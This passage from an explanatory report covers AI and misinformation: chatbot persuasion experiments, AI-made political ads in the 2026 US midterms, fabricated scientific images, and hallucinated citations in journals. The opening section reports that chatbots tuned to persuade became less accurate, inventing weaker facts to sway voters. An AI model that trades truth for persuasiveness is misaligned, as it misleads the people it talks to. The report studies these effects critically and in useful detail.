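A larger study, published in *Science* at the same time, helps to explain the errors. According to Vargiu and Nai, nearly 77,000 people held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect, and training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 50% more effective. With every technique combined, the estimated shift was 16 points on average and 26 among people who initially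 disagreed. The same settings made the models less accurate. Rand told *Science News* that this happens because a chatbot instructed to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

These results fit the views of the sceptics of 2023 in one respect, since Science News reports that the most persuasive chatbots did not need to cater to each person's beliefs. They fit less well with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that it is extremely difficult to convince people of falsehoods that go against their side, because a candidate's opponents shifted the most in Lin's experiments. But most of what those opponents heard was true, so the finding doesn't show that chatbots can persuade people to believe lies about their own candidate.

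*Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the paper, notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have put them on guard, but they gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, which few campaign messages get. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

Few voters seem to seek out such conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. If all of them had talked to a chatbot campaigning for the same candidate, and each conversation had been as effective as the pro-Harris ones, that candidate's share would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. Most people who ask chatbots about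 politics want plain facts. In one audit, most answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, though results were worse in Spanish.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns put money into AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September the count had risen to 164 ads and just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a tally of 220 ads in October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited the journalism institute Poynter, which attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

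The Wesleyan researchers also count ads that use AI visuals but are not deepfakes, and they still consider their totals an undercount. No US federal rule requires political ads to disclose their use of AI, and 69% of the ads the researchers had identified by September carried no disclaimer. The growth since 2024 is too large to be explained by better counting alone.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the election that the ads had not worked. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. But Talarico could have won by more without the deepfakes, and the side that bought most of the ads may have lost for unrelated reasons. Voters were not randomly assigned to see the ads, so the result rules out little beyond a decisive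 effect in the Texas race.

Researchers at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

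### How much AI misinformation does harm?

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tried to distinguish the amount of AI fakery from the damage it does. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, its project with the University of Westminster, examined 112 false or misleading items that AI had generated or altered, including videos, cloned audio and false statements by chatbots. People in the UK had seen these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The items were chosen to illustrate some of the possible effects, so the project's percentages do not apply to AI misinformation in general.

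The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items gave a substantially false or misleading impression, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a risk model to assess possible consequences such as violence, fraud, damage to health and changes in political attitudes. They found that 46 items (41%) had caused or contributed to a specific harm or had a substantial potential to do so, while the other 66 had little or no such potential. The share that demonstrably caused harm must be smaller than 41%, because that figure includes potential harm.

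Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported in October that AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation fact-checks. Meta had put the share at less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms around the 2024 elections. Much of the difference could come from what each organisation counts, since Full Fact chooses which claims to check and covers health, crime and scams as well as politics. Still, fact-checkers in 2024 found far more cheap fakes than deepfakes, and that gap has probably narrowed.

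## Fabricated images and references in research papers

A scientific journal can also spread fakes if researchers submit them and nobody notices. On 7 June 2023, three months before Jones's feature, *Nature* announced in an editorial that it would not publish photographs, illustrations or videos made with generative AI, except in articles about AI. Price (2023), in *Scholarly Communication*, quotes the editors' reasons. Researchers and editors need to know where an image came from to verify it, and image generators give no access to their sources. Authors must also credit the work they use and get consent from recognisable people and rights holders, which does not happen in common uses of these tools.

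Nature's rule for AI-generated text was milder than its rule for images. According to The Publication Plan's *No artificial ingredients* (2023), authors could still use AI to write if they documented it, but could not list an AI tool as an author. The editors' reasons for restricting images apply nearly as well to text, since chatbots don't reliably reveal their sources either. A better reason to be stricter about images is that a photograph in a research paper is often the evidence itself, while a sentence usually describes evidence that readers can look up.

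Such a ban depends on honest disclosure. Somebody who fabricates a microscope image will not label it, and fabrication was misconduct long before 2023, so the rule mainly restrains people who want to use AI for diagrams. It does have some use against carelessness, because an editor can apply a clear rule without proving intent to deceive. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a study over a manipulated figure in which the numbers on a tape measure were wrong. One author explained that they had used an AI tool only to reposition the tape measure. *Nature* described the case in a careers article, which Dementia Researcher reprinted.

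Springer Nature's current *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* still generally bars AI images. The ban covers photographs, scientific diagrams, cartoons and video, but not tables, flow charts or simple graphs. It also exempts tools built on specific scientific data that others can trace and check. Authors must declare any use of generative AI, even for copy editing.

PLOS allows AI tools if authors report how they used them, while *Cell Reports* prohibits AI-made graphical abstracts. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that using images as evidence raises very different issues from using them to explain something. Springer Nature's ban covers both, which seems too strict for diagrams and adds little protection against fraudulent photographs.

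### Fake blots and microscope images

The best-known AI figure in a scientific paper is a 2024 illustration of a rat with four enormous testes and a label reading "sserotgomar cells". It passed peer review, but readers soon noticed it. In November 2024, Diana Kwon wrote a news article for *Nature* about fakes that are much harder to detect. EASE's *AI-generated images threaten science* (2025) summarises her article.

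Many of the fabricated images imitate western blots. A western blot separates the proteins in a sample on a gel and shows the one of interest as a dark band, which is usually darker when there is more of the protein. A forger working in Photoshop might copy a band from one lane to another. An investigator can spot the copy because it has the same speckles and edges as the original, and there may be a straight seam where two backgrounds meet. An image generator creates the whole picture from scratch, so there is no copied band or seam to find. Elisabeth Bik, an image-forensics specialist, told Kwon that she sees "tonnes of papers" with blots that do not look real, "but there's no smoking gun". The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science* reports that she doesn't consider an odd look enough evidence to write to an editor.

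Kevin Patrick, who also investigates scientific images, expects software to catch today's fakes eventually. Forgers can't improve a figure that is already in print, so a detector developed years later can still expose it. His argument holds even if detectors never keep up with new fakes, as the history of the blink test suggests they may not.

In 2025 the sister journal *Nature Nanotechnology* published a comment article with microscope images of "nano-cheetos", a material that does not exist. Nadiia Davydiuk, a PhD researcher in Dresden, had made them with ChatGPT. Chemistry World reports that her team showed 250 scientists pairs of real and fake images, and that even experts found it essentially impossible to tell them apart. Mike Rossner, an image-integrity consultant, then ran the article through Proofig, a detector that several large publishers use, and it missed the fakes. When Proofig's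 founder ran the check himself, it flagged one figure. He said the software is set to avoid false alarms, which means it misses some fakes on the first pass.

Proofig claims to detect 98% of AI-generated microscope images and to flag only 0.02% of genuine ones. If those rates held in daily use, then among 10,000 images of which 50 were fake, it would catch 49 fakes and wrongly flag two genuine images. Rossner's trial suggests that the detection rate is lower for some new kinds of fake.

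Free detectors are much worse. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three of them on 48 fake and 48 genuine blots. The best, Is It AI, caught 46 of the fakes but also flagged 22 of the genuine blots. If one blot in 200 were fake, about 99 of every 100 of its flags would be wrong. Cropping the images from four lanes to two reduced the number of fakes the detector caught from 46 to 28.

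By October 2026 the forgeries had improved. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 genuine images of western blots and mouse tumours from published studies. They asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter each one to make the experiment appear to have a different result, for instance by keeping the background and reversing the trend in a protein. This took five to ten attempts on average. They showed the resulting 104 images to 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers familiar with such pictures.

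The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time on average. Half the images were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. The reviewers called 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the genuine images fake.

Luo and colleagues measured the detectors by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure does not depend on how high a score the user requires before treating an image as fake. The best of three commercial detectors reached 0.790, so it would score the genuine image higher in about one pair in five. The detector Is It AI scored 0.733, compared with 0.90 in Gosselin's test, but the two results are only loosely comparable because Gosselin's fakes did not start from real images.

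The team kept only the successful forgeries, so the study doesn't measure how often an attempt works. But a fraudster would also throw away the failures. A more important limitation is that all three detectors were designed for general pictures, and none was the specialised software that publishers use.

Both teams would prefer that journals ask for the raw files behind a figure, which are harder to fake than a picture in a PDF. Luo and colleagues also want journal staff to check the files' metadata and reviewers to look for biologically implausible results. Quinn Besford, who led the Dresden work, adds that reviewers should stop demanding perfect pictures. A few stray particles don't invalidate a finding, and the pressure for clean images encourages people to tidy them. Kwon's article also mentions watermarks for raw images.

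### *Nature*'s count of invalid references

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature that *Nature* ran in April, is about language models producing references to publications that do not exist. It begins with Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers. Early in 2026 he learned that a dentistry article had cited him. The title in the reference resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI, a publication's unique identifier, did not lead to his preprint. One of the dentistry authors said that a language model had suggested the reference.

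These references are often convincing because they combine real parts. One of the feature's examples has three authors who really have published together, a real journal, a volume number that fits the year, and a DOI that begins the way the journal's DOIs do. It comes from an experiment by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote reviews of mental health research and invented 35 of the 176 references. It invented 6% of the references for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder, presumably because its training data included less research on that disorder. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so checking that the link works isn't enough.

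*Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, a British company, to estimate how many such references reach print. The company randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including book chapters and conference papers. It took equal numbers for each month from five publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley.

The company's software looked for the closest match to each reference and flagged serious faults, such as a wrong title, DOI or journal. It treated a reference as especially suspicious if the paper should have been easy to find and wasn't. Each publication then got a risk score, based on how many of its references had serious faults and how likely those faults were to come from AI. To estimate that likelihood, the company had two AI models write 20,000 artificial papers and recorded which citation errors were most common.

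*Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 publications with the highest scores by hand. They followed links or DOIs, searched the web and looked in journal archives. In 65, at least one reference was invalid, meaning that the publication it cited did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, though the software had misread the format of some. The other 13 were unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in other languages or contained mistakes that a person could easily have made.

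Naddaf and Quill then applied the rate in the sample to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025:

65 ÷ 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

The reported estimate is more than 110,000. With only 65 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 86,000 to 141,000, even for a representative sample. This sample was not representative, because the five publishers contributed equally regardless of size and no others were included.

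Kathryn Weber-Boer of the analytics firm Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher. Smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references, and fields such as computer science, where many authors use AI to write, may be worse affected. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with untraceable references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at one conference in 2025. The journalists also stopped checking after 100 publications, although the software had found some risk in a few hundred more. The count of 65 is therefore closer to a minimum for the sample. If the 13 unclear cases were also invalid, the estimate would rise to about 137,000.

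It is less certain that AI produced all these references. People garbled references long before chatbots existed, and the feature gives no equivalent count for an earlier year. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, says that the typical faults have changed since language models became common. His observation is good evidence that AI produced many of the 65, but it doesn't establish how many.

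Two of the people behind these judgements have relevant commercial ties. Morley's company sells reference-screening software to publishers, so it benefits from a high count. The feature discloses that the Holtzbrinck group operates Weber-Boer's firm, Digital Science, and is the majority shareholder of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*. The figure of 65 would be hard to trust without the journalists' hand check, which failed to confirm more than a third of the company's top suspects. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five other reference checkers on 33 faulty and 71 sound references. The most sensitive caught 32 of the faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the sound ones, and all five wrongly flagged at least 20.

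### Two larger counts

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate had therefore risen about tenfold since 2023.

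One in 458 is 0.22%, about a seventh of the rate in *Nature*'s sample for the same year. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, 97 million out of 126 million, so invented references without either were not counted. They also used AI to distinguish fabrications from formatting errors, and Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, complained that they had published too little detail about how this worked. The rise since 2023 is easier to trust than the rate itself, because the team used the same method throughout.

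In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for ordinary human error. They measured the share of cited titles they could not match to any database before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the later excess to AI. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in four large collections of papers for 2025. In one collection, PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in its open-access papers over more than three years. Their method includes references without identifiers, but it can't show which individual references are fake. Anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would also inflate the estimate.

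| Count | What it counts as a problem | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications with at least one reference that a hand check showed to be invalid | 1.6% of publications |
| Topaz's audit | Papers with a reference whose identifier does not fit and whose title is in none of the databases searched | 0.22% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Untraceable titles above the level before language models | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August, depending on the collection |

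Newer models may invent fewer references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the chatbot invented 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, compared with 20% for GPT-4o on mental health, though the subjects differ. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But the rate of fake references measured by Topaz was still rising in February, and papers written with older models will keep appearing for some time. Topaz also points out that better AI won't correct the fake references already in print.

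### Correction, retraction or misconduct?

All five publishers in *Nature*'s sample said they check references and would investigate the flagged papers. Springer Nature said it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and doesn't let the authors resubmit. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* reports that the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for researchers who submit fake references.

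Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. But when Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Both can be true if journals reject many bad manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

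Publishers have been slower with papers already in print. In February 2026, 98.4% of the papers in Topaz's audit had received no correction, retraction or other notice. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that cites a *Nature* article Retraction Watch's co-founder never wrote. The paper was still unchanged a year later. In a faster case, Taylor & Francis took six months to retract an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals. At least nine of the 31 references were faulty, according to Retraction Watch, and the editors could not explain them.

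Editors disagree about how severely journals should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fake references are incidental to the findings, and 91% of the affected papers had no more than two. Topaz's approach seems fairer, though it requires editors to judge whether each fake reference matters to the findings.

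Whether the author committed misconduct is a separate question, which the author's institution usually decides. US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that an invented reference can count as fabricated data if the findings depend on it. In their example, a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a side effect of a drug, but the five articles do not exist. Recklessness is enough under the policy, even without intent, and they consider it reckless to use a tool known for inventing references without checking its output.

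Resnik and Hosseini admit that nobody had this in mind when the US government wrote its definition, and that institutions have rarely found misconduct on the basis of recklessness alone. Their test can also give odd results. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references without checking them, and most of the references could not be found in public databases. Because a commentary's references are not normally data, this would probably not be misconduct under the test, while a single invented study in a systematic review could be. The distinction matters because Topaz's team found that review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.
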